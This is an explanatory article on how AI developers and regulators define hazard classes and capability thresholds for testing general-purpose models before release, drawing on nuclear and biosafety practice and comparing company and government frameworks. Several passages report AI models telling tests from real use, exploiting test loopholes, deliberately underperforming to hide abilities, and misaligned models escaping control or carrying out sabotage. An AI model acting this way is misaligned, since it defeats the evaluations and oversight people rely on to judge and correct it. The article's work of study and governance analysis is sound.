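# Risk categories and testing thresholds for general-purpose AI before release

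## Hazard, risk and testing before release

Testing before release is the main way AI companies, and increasingly governments, try to find out whether a new general-purpose AI model is too dangerous to release to the public. General-purpose AI models can perform such a wide range of tasks that nobody can list their uses in advance. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many writers call the most capable ones "frontier AI". Companies sort possible harms into a few broad groups, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, rather than testing for every harm they can imagine. For each group, they decide what level of ability in a model would call for stronger protection, then test whether the model has reached that level. The results may delay the release, change the protections around the model, or make no difference.

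Most of the vocabulary is older than AI. Engineers developed it for machines, chemicals and consumer products, and people who write about AI sometimes use it loosely.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. That probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether something triggers it, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm.

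*Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, uses a puddle to explain the difference between hazard and risk. Water on the floor is a hazard, and a broken wrist from slipping on it would be a harm. The risk depends on how many people cross the room, how easily they slip and how badly they fall. A barrier across the doorway reduces the risk, although the water is still there. The barrier is a safeguard, meaning any measure that removes a hazard or reduces a risk. Somebody may still climb over it, and the risk that remains with the safeguard in place is called the residual risk.

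ISO/IEC rank measures that design a hazard out above guards and barriers, and both above instructions to the user, because even good guards fail and people ignore instructions. Mopping a wet floor, for example, is better than blocking the door. Most AI safeguards are closer to barriers. A company trains its model to refuse certain requests, checks who its users are and watches for misuse, but the underlying ability stays in the model. Filtering the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material is closer to designing the hazard out. Research suggests that this can work for some knowledge about biological threats, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on which more than 100 experts advised.

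*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives a simple AI example from cybercrime. A criminal group with moderate resources attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A model that can write code and convincing messages reduces the skill and time each attack takes, so the group attacks and succeeds more often. The hazard is the model's ability, and the harm is the firms' losses. The whole account, which names an actor, a means and an outcome, is a threat scenario. It belongs to the hazard class of cyberattack. A hazard class is a broad group of possible harms that people treat together, and this one also includes very different scenarios, such as a state disabling another country's power grid.

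Suppose, for illustration, that criminals attempt 1,000 such attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $100,000, or $2 million a year. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected loss rises to 2,000 × 0.04 × $100,000, or $8 million. If the developer then adds safeguards that reduce attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 2.5%, the residual risk is $3 million a year. The model accounts for $1 million of that, since the criminals were already causing the other $2 million without it.

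Ransomware attacks are common enough that someone could try to estimate their probability from real figures. Nobody has the data to do this for an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. This is the basic reason developers and regulators use broad risk categories and capability levels instead of assigning a probability to each event.

Calculating risk also does not settle how much loss is too much. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which still allows some risk, and they base the tolerable level on society's current values. A company therefore always accepts some risk when it releases a model, whether or not it quantifies that risk.

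### Why general-purpose AI is hard to assess

A conventional safety assessment starts with who is likely to use the product, what it is for, and how people can predictably misuse it, all of which ISO/IEC ask the assessor to identify. That list is manageable for a ladder, but not for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and plans journeys. The same few models also underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific risk standards date from when an AI system did one job, and that most organisations still do not work systematically through how people could misuse a model.

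A model's ability also depends on what people connect to it and how they ask. Testers may allow it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than a later user will, and small differences in wording can change its score. Testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability are called elicitation, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a reassuring score may reflect the testing conditions more than the model.

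Developers keep improving a model after its initial training, and other companies adapt it further for their own products. A test result applies only to one version of a model with one set of tools, so it can be out of date within months.

Finally, the harms that worry people most have little or no accident record. Aviation engineers can study crashes. People who assess AI have incident databases, but Ziosi and colleagues note that these rely on voluntary reports and tend to collect whatever made the news, which may not be what is most likely or most severe. Reporting systems might fill this gap, but the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group with international contributors, examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Even a better record would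 be of limited help with harms that have never happened, and the same group considers the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe insufficiently understood.

Pre-release tests can miss even everyday harms. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice and supporting conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. Bengio and colleagues call this difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". It makes it hard for governments to decide when to act, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

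Thresholds fixed in advance let a developer commit to what it will do if a test shows a certain ability, without first settling whether that ability will ever appear. They are only a partial solution, because the commitment depends on how reliably the test detects the ability.

### From hazard class to release decision

Risk management in other industries has four core steps. In identification, the organisation finds the hazards and describes how they could lead to harm. In analysis, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. In evaluation, it compares that estimate with a limit set beforehand. If the risk is over the limit, mitigation follows. The organisation adds safeguards and reassesses the risk, and repeats this until it has made the risk tolerable or abandoned the product. Ziosi and colleagues add a planning step before these four, in which the organisation sets its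 scope and its limits.

The word "evaluation" often causes confusion because in AI it usually means a test of what a model can do, which is part of the analysis step, while in risk management it means the later comparison with the limit. A company can therefore run many AI evaluations without doing any risk evaluation.

Testing a general-purpose model before release passes through the same steps, in a chain of seven links.

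| Link in the chain | Risk-management step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Define a hazard class | Identification | The class is too narrow and leaves out the scenario that later happens. |
| Select the models to test | Planning | A dangerous model falls outside the selection rule and nobody tests it. |
| Set a risk limit | Planning | The limit is so vague that nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it. |
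| Derive a capability threshold | Planning | A mistaken account of how ability leads to harm puts the threshold in the wrong place. |
| Run the tests | Analysis | The testers fail to bring out the model's full ability. |
| Interpret the results | Analysis | Analysts treat the absence of a finding as evidence that the danger is absent. |
| Decide on release | Evaluation, then mitigation if the risk is too high | A company under competitive pressure accepts too much risk, or trusts safeguards that later fail. |

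In the ransomware case, a company classifies the risk as cyberattack. Its new model qualifies for testing because it is the company's most capable yet. The company sets its risk limit, which is the rise in yearly losses it would find unacceptable. Its analysts then work out the capability threshold, the level of ability a model would need to raise losses that far. This might be the ability to carry out most of an attack for someone with little training. Testers give the model suitable tools and simulated tasks, and it completes some of the tasks. The analysts must judge whether it could also succeed against a real firm with people defending it. The company then releases the model, releases it with stronger safeguards, or holds it back.

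*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the usual reason for setting both a risk limit and a capability threshold. A risk limit, which the paper calls a risk threshold, directly addresses what people care about. For example, it might require that a model raise the chance of a stated amount of criminal damage by no more than a stated number of percentage points. However, estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. Capability is easier to measure, but it is only a stand-in for risk, since the same capability does more damage where there are many attackers and defences are poor. The paper therefore recommends that companies use the risk limit to help set the capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold when they make decisions.

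In practice, companies often skip the risk limit. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that no company appeared to have stated clearly what likelihood and severity of harm it would accept, and two years later Ziosi and colleagues still describe capability thresholds as the usual test of acceptability. The table therefore shows the order the reasoning should follow, which companies follow inconsistently. The omission matters because, without a stated risk limit, outsiders can ask whether a model crossed a capability threshold but have little basis for saying that the threshold is in the wrong place.

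Errors made early in this process are also hard to correct later. Excellent testing cannot make up for a badly placed threshold, or for a failure to select a model for testing. The last step is the developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check this judgement before release.

### Where the approach came from

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed company policies built on these ideas in 2023, and AI companies began to publish them that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Governments took up the approach at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. On the opening day, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies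 spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also promised to explain how they had chosen those thresholds, to proceed only if residual risk would stay below them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments were voluntary, and each company could define its thresholds by ability, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting of use or some other factor. At the close of the summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024). By December 2025, METR counted twelve published company policies,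 nine of them with capability thresholds. The European Union and California had also begun to turn parts of the practice into rules by then. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's writing group recommended a similar approach for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, with tests for dangerous abilities before deployment and capability thresholds set in advance.

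## Defining hazard classes when event probabilities are uncertain

Suppose one possible misuse of a model would kill 10,000 people. Some experts put the chance of it happening at one in a million a year and others at one in a thousand, and no evidence rules out either figure. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number killed, so they could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 a year.

A developer might want to use that figure to place the event in one of several ordered risk tiers, each with its own required measures. If the tiers run from 0.01 to 0.1 expected deaths a year, from 0.1 to 1, and from 1 to 10, the estimate covers all three, so the developer cannot tell from it which measures to take.

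Choosing a value midway between the two probabilities still leaves the tier undecided, because the midpoint depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale, the midpoint gives about 5 expected deaths a year. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has the same length, it gives about 0.3. These figures fall in different tiers, and we know nothing about the event that would justify choosing one over the other.

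It would take far too long to learn the probability of a rare event from experience. If the true chance were one in a thousand per year, there would be a 99% chance of ten years passing without the event. Rejecting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 uneventful years. Developers and regulators therefore need to define hazard classes by something they can observe or agree on now.

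### Ways to define a class without a probability

The simplest substitute for expected harm is severity, or how bad the event would be if it happened. Aviation regulators similarly grade equipment failures by their effect on the flight. On this basis, an event that kills 10,000 people belongs in a high class whether its chance is one in a million or one in a thousand. However, severity alone is little help in choosing tests. An epidemic and a long power failure could kill the same number of people, but they call for different experts, tests and safeguards. Severity can also be unknown. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the severity of a loss of control over AI as hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

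Another option is to group harms by their source. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish hazards, which are inherently harmful, such as high voltage or a pathogen, from other sources of risk, such as poor data or confusion over who makes decisions. For AI models, the source is usually an ability, such as skill at finding flaws in software. This grouping is useful because testers can examine an ability before release, but an ability does harm only in certain circumstances. A model that can find software flaws is more dangerous when it can also run programs and reach the internet, and Ziosi and colleagues find that company policies cover such conditions less systematically than ability itself. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to correct this by searching for hazards under several headings, including a system's abilities, its knowledge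 of particular fields, the actions it can take and the parts of society it could affect.

Developers can also group harms by pathway, the chain of steps from the model to the harm. Many frauds and intrusions begin with a deceptive message, so a safeguard against such messages might prevent several kinds of harm. Wisakanto and colleagues trace pathways forwards from a system's features and backwards from possible harms, which makes them less likely to overlook a step. But an AI system may cause harm through a pathway that nobody identified, and classes built from known pathways would leave it out. This is less of a problem for a power network, because engineers can diagram how its components fail.

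A classification by actor separates lone amateurs, criminal groups and states, because help that would greatly improve an amateur's chances may add nothing to what a state laboratory can already do. But developers know little about these actors, and Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to study them. A model's classification can also change after release, because an unchanged model becomes riskier if a skilled new group appears. This approach leaves out accidents, which have no malicious actor, and cases in which an AI system itself departs from what its operators want.

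Finally, a developer can choose a few threat scenarios to represent a whole class. Caputo and colleagues suggest defining the highest tier by the full scenario and the lower tiers by partial versions of it. For cyberattacks, the highest tier might be a model that enables a small group to shut down a regional power grid, and a lower tier might be one that gets the group into the power company's office network but no further. Scenarios are concrete enough to test and debate, but they leave out any threat that wasn't chosen. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a single AI risk may consist of several interacting scenarios, none of them dominant, and that lists of risks can look complete when they are not.

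None of these methods is sufficient alone, but they complement each other. Severity can show which harms deserve a class, and source can show what to test. Scenarios then supply the actor and the pathway needed to connect a test score clearly to harm.

### When to use numbers anyway

Caputo and colleagues prefer quantitative tiers, which state a percentage chance of a given amount of harm. For risks that nobody can measure this way, they recommend scenario-based tiers. Their last resort is capability-based tiers, which depend only on what a model can do.

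The order reflects how much information about risk each method keeps. A quantitative tier includes both likelihood and severity. A scenario-based tier keeps severity and a description of how the harm would occur, but not a numerical likelihood. A capability-based tier keeps only one of the causes. Caputo and colleagues add that capability tests can miss danger in a model whose abilities are uneven, do not show how much harm would follow if safeguards failed, and establish only a lower bound on what a model can do.

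A quantitative tier can set a different probability limit for each kind of harm. For example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable but a 95% chance unacceptable, while for a serious harm a 1% chance might be acceptable but a 5% chance unacceptable. Such figures let outsiders see how much risk a company is accepting. They also let a company compare safeguards by how far each one reduces the risk and what it costs.

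Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattack the hazard class most suitable for this treatment. Security specialists have long managed the risk, and existing reports of attacks provide a baseline. Small harms will also probably come before large ones, because attackers can exploit weak systems before they can break into well-defended ones. These early incidents would help analysts correct their estimates. Loss of control has no comparable record, and damage to fundamental rights may not fit a numerical scale.

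The ordering conflicts less than it seems to with the advice of Koessler and colleagues to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Their advice is about which measurement a company should act on now. Caputo and colleagues describe what a tier should ideally mean, and they expect capability tests to remain the baseline.

The ordering has no rule for moving from one method to the next. Caputo and colleagues would give up quantitative estimates when these have "unacceptably large error bars", but they set no figure and leave the criteria to future work. One possible rule, suggested by the opening example, is that an estimate can classify a risk only if most of its range fits inside a single tier. If each tier spans a factor of ten, an estimate uncertain by a factor of three will often meet this test, but one uncertain by a factor of a thousand will not.

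Wisakanto and colleagues are more optimistic about rough numbers. Where data are missing, they ask assessors to choose a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, each covering perhaps one order of magnitude, and to record their reasons. They also break complicated scenarios into parts that are easier to judge. This makes the reasoning easier to check but does not necessarily narrow the result. If an event requires three steps and each step's probability is uncertain by a factor of ten, the event's probability could still be uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

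### What grouping does to uncertainty

Broad classes may have a statistical advantage. An insurer can predict the total claims from many houses quite well without knowing which house will burn down, because overestimates for some houses offset underestimates for others. Errors may or may not offset each other in the same way when a developer adds up estimates for many AI scenarios.

In a simple model, n scenarios have the same expected loss. Each estimate has its own independent error, with relative uncertainty c (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A value of 3 means the estimate is very rough. The scenarios also share one uncertain factor, such as the number of capable attackers, which multiplies every expected loss and has relative uncertainty s. If there are twice as many capable attackers as analysts think, every scenario is twice as likely as they think.

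The loss from the whole class is the shared factor multiplied by the sum of the separate scenarios. Adding n independent scenarios divides their squared relative uncertainty by n, which leaves c²/n. When two independent quantities multiply each other, one plus the squared relative uncertainty of the result equals (1 + s²) times (1 + c²/n). The relative uncertainty U of the class total therefore follows from:

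U² = (1 + s²)(1 + c²/n) − 1

With c = 3, the formula gives these values of U:

| Scenarios in the class | No shared uncertainty (s = 0) | Large shared uncertainty (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 2.0 |

Grouping a hundred scenarios that have no shared factor reduces the relative uncertainty from 3 to 0.3. If the scenarios share a factor whose relative uncertainty, s, is 2, grouping a hundred leaves the total at about 2.1, and adding another 9,900 barely lowers it. The uncertainty can never fall below s, however many scenarios the class contains.

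If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that analysts often use for quantities uncertain by large multiples, c = 3 means that the top of the 90% range is about 150 times the bottom. For a hundred grouped scenarios without a shared factor, that ratio is less than three, so the range may fit within a tenfold tier. With the shared factor, the ratio is still about 70, and the class is almost as hard to place in a tier as a single event.

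Errors shared across scenarios are common in this field. Analysts may misjudge the number of attackers or the quality of defences across a whole industry. Testers who fail to bring out a model's full ability will underestimate it in every scenario that uses that ability. Listing more scenarios corrects none of these errors. A better count of capable attackers would reduce the uncertainty more, which strengthens the case for having governments supply that information.

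The calculation also assumes that the scenarios contribute similar amounts to the expected loss. If one scenario accounts for half of the loss and 99 others share the rest, the relative uncertainty with no shared factor is about 1.5 instead of 0.3. For many catastrophic risks, a few extreme scenarios may account for most of the expected harm.

Shared errors affect comparisons between models less than they affect estimates of each model's risk. If two models face the same unknown number of attackers, that number cancels out when analysts divide one model's total for a hazard class by the other's. Analysts may have good reason to believe that one model is three times as risky as another while having little idea how risky either is. They can then rank the models, but they can't tell from the ratio alone whether either falls below a fixed limit.

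### Nuclear facilities and biological laboratories

Other fields dealt with the same difficulty long before AI developers did. The US Department of Energy sorts its laboratories, reactors and plants that handle radioactive material by what could happen in an accident. The department's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) defines a hazard "without regard to the likelihood or credibility of accident scenarios", and its *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) describes the sorting method.

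Hazard Category 1 is for facilities that could cause significant harm beyond the site, mainly large reactors. Category 2 facilities could cause significant harm across the site, and Category 3 facilities only in the immediate area. Facilities with less potential for harm are "Below Hazard Category 3" and are exempt from the main safety-analysis rules.

For most facilities other than reactors, the category depends on the quantity of radioactive material. The Department sets a threshold quantity for each substance by working backwards from a radiation dose, measured in rem. The Category 2 threshold is the amount that, if released, would give 1 rem to a person just under 300 metres away. The Category 3 threshold is the amount that would give 10 rem at 30 metres. The older Category 3 thresholds derive partly from an international limit of 5 rem a year for radiation workers.

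Facilities often hold several substances, so analysts divide the quantity of each by its threshold for a hazard category and add the results. If a building holds 40% of the threshold for one substance and 70% for another, the sum is 1.1. Because this is above 1, the building belongs in that category even though neither substance would put it there alone.

This first screening leaves out most details of the building. A later step accounts for the material's form and location, and for what could drive it into the air. If the threshold is based on a thousandth of the material becoming airborne, and analysis shows that only a ten-thousandth could, the threshold rises tenfold. Analysts must still assume an unmitigated release, in which no measure meant to prevent or contain the accident works.

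Likelihood still plays a small role. Analysts may dismiss an operational accident if physical laws make it impossible, or if it would require many unlikely human errors that nobody had any reason to make. They cannot dismiss a physically possible accident just because its probability appears to be below one in a million a year. They consider human motives but exclude deliberate harm, which is an important difference from AI, where deliberate misuse is one of the main concerns.

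The U.S. Department of Energy still uses hazard categories. *Facility Safety* (2026), a department order approved in August, applies its design and fire-protection requirements to facilities in Hazard Categories 1, 2 and 3.

Biological laboratories have long used four biosafety levels, each of which adds stricter working practices, equipment and building design to the one below. The World Health Organization (WHO) also placed disease-causing agents in four risk groups, largely according to how serious the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. Because the numbers matched, many people wrongly assumed that an agent in group 3 always needed a level 3 laboratory. The risk also depends on what staff do with the agent and how well they do it. For example, an agent in a sealed sample is less dangerous than the same agent in a procedure that produces a fine spray.

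WHO responded by dropping both the risk groups and the biosafety levels from the fourth edition of its manual, published in December 2020, as the UAB's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021) reports. Laboratories now begin by assessing the particular work, and WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* describes the aim as balancing safety measures with the actual risk. The manual still has ordered levels of protection. According to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, "heightened control measures" cover the topics formerly under levels 2 and 3, and "maximum containment measures" cover those formerly under level 4.

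American laboratories still use the four biosafety levels. A September 2026 article in the trade magazine Lab Manager stresses that the level results from a risk assessment, so the same organism may need different levels for different work. The main US manual, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, makes assessing each procedure its core principle because, it says, no single document can cover every combination of risks and precautions.

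A fixed classification is more reliable for nuclear material than for infectious agents because the quantity of nuclear material limits the harm it can cause. A small sample of an infectious agent can multiply, so the amount a laboratory holds is a much weaker guide to how far the harm could spread.

### What could replace the quantity of material in AI

For an AI model, one candidate is the amount of computing used to train it. Developers know this figure early, and Caputo and colleagues recommend using computing, data and model design to forecast ability and assign a preliminary tier before training begins. A company could then use the tier to decide, for instance, how well to protect the model against theft during training. The forecast is less reliable for models specialised in fields such as biology and for models that gain ability by spending longer reasoning about each question.

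Measured ability is closer to the source of harm. The equivalent of an unmitigated release would be to test the model without its safeguards and then ask what someone could do with it. Assuming the safeguards are absent is sensible if outsiders can steal a model or get around its refusals. Caputo and colleagues conclude that an extremely capable model may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards its developer adds, if attackers can remove them.

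Ability differs from radioactive material, however. A nuclear facility must base its category on the largest quantity of material it may hold, which is an upper bound, whereas a capability test establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do. Analysts can calculate the dose from a quantity of material, but no similar formula converts a test score into deaths or financial losses. And while they can add up fractions of nuclear thresholds, nobody knows whether a model with 40% of a dangerous ability in chemistry and 70% of one in computer intrusion is dangerous overall.

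Thousands of people can use a model at the same time, and a thief can copy it, whereas a kilogram of radioactive material can be in only one place. A model's total hazard therefore depends on access as well as ability. The best available counterpart to the quantity of radioactive material is probably what the model can do without safeguards, together with who could obtain it and what they could connect it to. Training computation is useful as an early warning that a model needs to be assessed on these points.

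### Objections to broad classes

Classifying hazards by severity alone puts two events that would each kill 10,000 people in the same class, even if one is a thousand times more likely. This can lead to excessive regulation, with money and attention going to unlikely dangers while people lose the benefits of a useful product. WHO's change of approach suggests that this objection matters in practice, since laboratories had been linking the required protection too closely to the type of agent.

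The usual reply is that a class need not determine the final decision. In the nuclear system, the category mainly determines how much analysis a facility must do, and further analysis may lower the category. Similarly, a developer would use severity to decide how thoroughly to test for a harm, and the test results to decide what restrictions to impose. This answers the objection only if the developer does use the test results, rather than imposing the full restrictions based on severity alone.

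Another complaint is that broad classes hide important differences. An average across all cyberattacks, for example, describes neither ransomware against a small firm nor the disabling of a national power grid. Narrower classes would help, but there would be many more of them, with less evidence about each and more gaps between them. A reasonable compromise is to use the broad class to decide who is responsible for the tests, and to set tiers separately for each scenario within it. The few scenarios that could account for most of the total harm then need their own tests.

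The hardest objection to answer is that companies can manipulate class boundaries. Ziosi and colleagues warn that organisations may try to exploit thresholds and definitions to reduce the rules that apply to them. For example, a developer could define a class so narrowly that its own model falls just outside it.

Boundaries can also move without bad intent. In its *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2021), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent US oversight body, found that the Department of Energy allowed contractors to categorize facilities using three documents. One of them made a less cautious assumption about how the lungs absorb certain materials. For several common substances, a facility using that document could hold two to three times as much material as one using the 2018 standard and still stay in Category 3.

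Department staff replied that analysts could adjust these thresholds for individual facilities. The Board pointed out that the document discussed adjusting only for how much material would escape and did not require anyone to check the chemical form, which was the source of the problem. The Board had already recommended a single mandatory version of the standard. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Regulatory Analysis of Potential Changes to Department of Energy Hazard Categorization*, the Department then committed to proposing that its standard be written into the regulation.

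The Board's review also shows how a classification error can go undetected. A lower category requires a simpler analysis, which may miss hazards that a fuller one would find. If the first screening puts a facility below Category 3, the facility gets no further categorisation, even if an accident there could release more than the thresholds assume. The same could happen to an AI model that an early screening marks as low risk, because nobody would then run the tests that might prove the screening wrong.

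Nuclear rules for dividing up a site may offer a way to resist manipulation. An operator that wants two buildings categorised separately must show at the first screening that they are physically separate, share no ventilation system or process pipes, and would not both fail in one fire. This puts the burden of proof on the party that benefits from the division, and an AI developer could face a similar requirement if it wanted to separately assess two models that users can easily combine. Caputo and colleagues also recommend margins of error at the edges of tiers, with wider margins where measurement is poor and where the tier is more serious. These margins make a small favourable assumption less likely to change the result, though people can still argue about where the boundary lies.

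### Choosing without a single probability

Even with a well-defined hazard class, a developer still has to decide how to act. Decision theorists use the term "imprecise probability" when the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single value within it. They have proposed several rules for acting on such a range, and different rules can lead to different decisions.

The event in the earlier example would kill 10,000 people and has a yearly chance of between one in a million and one in a thousand. A hypothetical safeguard would prevent it completely but would also block a medical use of the model that saves six lives a year. Six people would therefore die each year with the safeguard, compared with an expected 0.01 to 10 without it.

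- **Maxmin expected utility**, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, compares the worst expected result of each option. Ten deaths are worse than six, so the developer should adopt the safeguard.
- **Minimax regret** compares each option with the one that would have been best had the developer known the true probability. Adopting the safeguard could cost 5.99 lives a year more than necessary, and rejecting it could cost four. The developer should reject it.
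- **The Hurwicz rule**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected results. It favours the safeguard if the developer gives the worst result a weight above about 60%.
- **E-admissibility**, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. The safeguard is better if the chance is above six in ten thousand and worse if it is below, so the rule permits either choice.

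Analysts of climate and disaster risk often use Robust Decision Making, in which they test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them, even if it is not the best in any. Ziosi and colleagues report that such techniques remain largely untested for advanced AI.

All of these rules still require judgement, because someone must choose the rule and set the range. Under maxmin, only the ends of the range matter. If an expert persuades the developer to raise the upper limit from one in a thousand to one in five hundred, the worst expected result without the safeguard doubles to 20 deaths a year. If nobody can defend any upper limit, the worst case is that the event is certain, so the rule classifies the harm by severity alone.

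## The hazard classes now in use

Developers and lawmakers have mostly dealt with this uncertainty by naming a few kinds of harm severe enough to need attention however unlikely they are. Their lists overlap but differ on cyberattack, manipulation and how much damage counts.

The European Union's list of hazard classes is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's list is in the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which defines "catastrophic risk". Three large developers also publish their own lists, OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google's current list is from version 3.1, dated April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July,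 and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

OpenAI's list is due to change. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the existing text dates from December 2023. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still judged its newest model under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, so the table uses the April 2025 version.

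| Hazard class | EU Code | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in two rows | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Under research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes | Partly, under research | Yes, as misalignment | Yes, as misalignment | Yes |
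| AI that speeds up AI research | No separate class | Yes | Yes, in the same domain as misalignment | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | Yes, as exploratory | No | No |
| Smallest harm that counts | No number | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number | No number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. One possible cause is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's category for this risk covers models that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets, which could let the models carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Its category for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but the company currently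 tests only for AI research, partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

All five lists fully agree only on biological and chemical weapons. They differ on other classes partly because they serve different purposes, and one company may publish more than one list. OpenAI, for example, published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to meet its legal duties in Europe and California. This framework contains the EU's four classes, including manipulation, and OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation of its approach.

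Anthropic has at least three lists of hazards. Its main policy has no entry for cyberattack, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) recorded that the company was then treating cyber operations as an emerging category. Anthropic's separate framework for California does cover cyber offence. Its proposal for legislation (2026) has four categories, which are biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and AI that automates its own development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A hazard's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that a company ignores it, but does show that the thresholds and promises in that document don't cover it.

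### How a hazard gets onto a list

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. A hazard must meet five criteria, which The Decoder summarises as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Plausible means that OpenAI can describe a believable route to the harm, and measurable means that it can test for the model capability that could lead to it. Novel means that people cannot already cause the harm in the same way with older tools.

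Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI keeps a second group of "Research Categories" for areas that might cause severe harm but do not yet qualify. These are long-range autonomy, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt, deliberate underperformance on tests, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

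Nobody doubts the severity of nuclear weapons, but they seem to fall short mainly on the first two criteria, a believable route and a usable test. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the threat outside a classified setting. A weapon-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment.

Requiring a usable test is practical, because a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger safeguards. But a hazard may then stay off the list because the science is immature, even if the danger is considerable. Deliberate underperformance is the most awkward example, since a model that hid its abilities could make every tracked category look safer than it is.

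Google chooses its hazard domains without a checklist like OpenAI's. Its staff consider a wide range of risks, using the characteristics of its models, the company's own classifications and outside research, and choose the domains where severe harm from future models seems most likely. Within each domain, they trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identify the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Google describes the research behind its choice of domains as early and continues to look for others. Without a checklist, Google has more freedom than OpenAI to include a poorly understood hazard, and it lists nuclear weapons and manipulation. Its omissions are also harder to challenge, because it has not published a test that a hazard must pass to be included.

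According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU Code requires a developer to work out which risks its model could pose, given what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what users can connect it to. The developer must also include the four named classes, even if its own analysis does not identify them. It then writes scenarios for every risk it has identified, and its testing should include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

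The four classes are a minimum. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so a developer could find that its model poses another risk, such as one to privacy.

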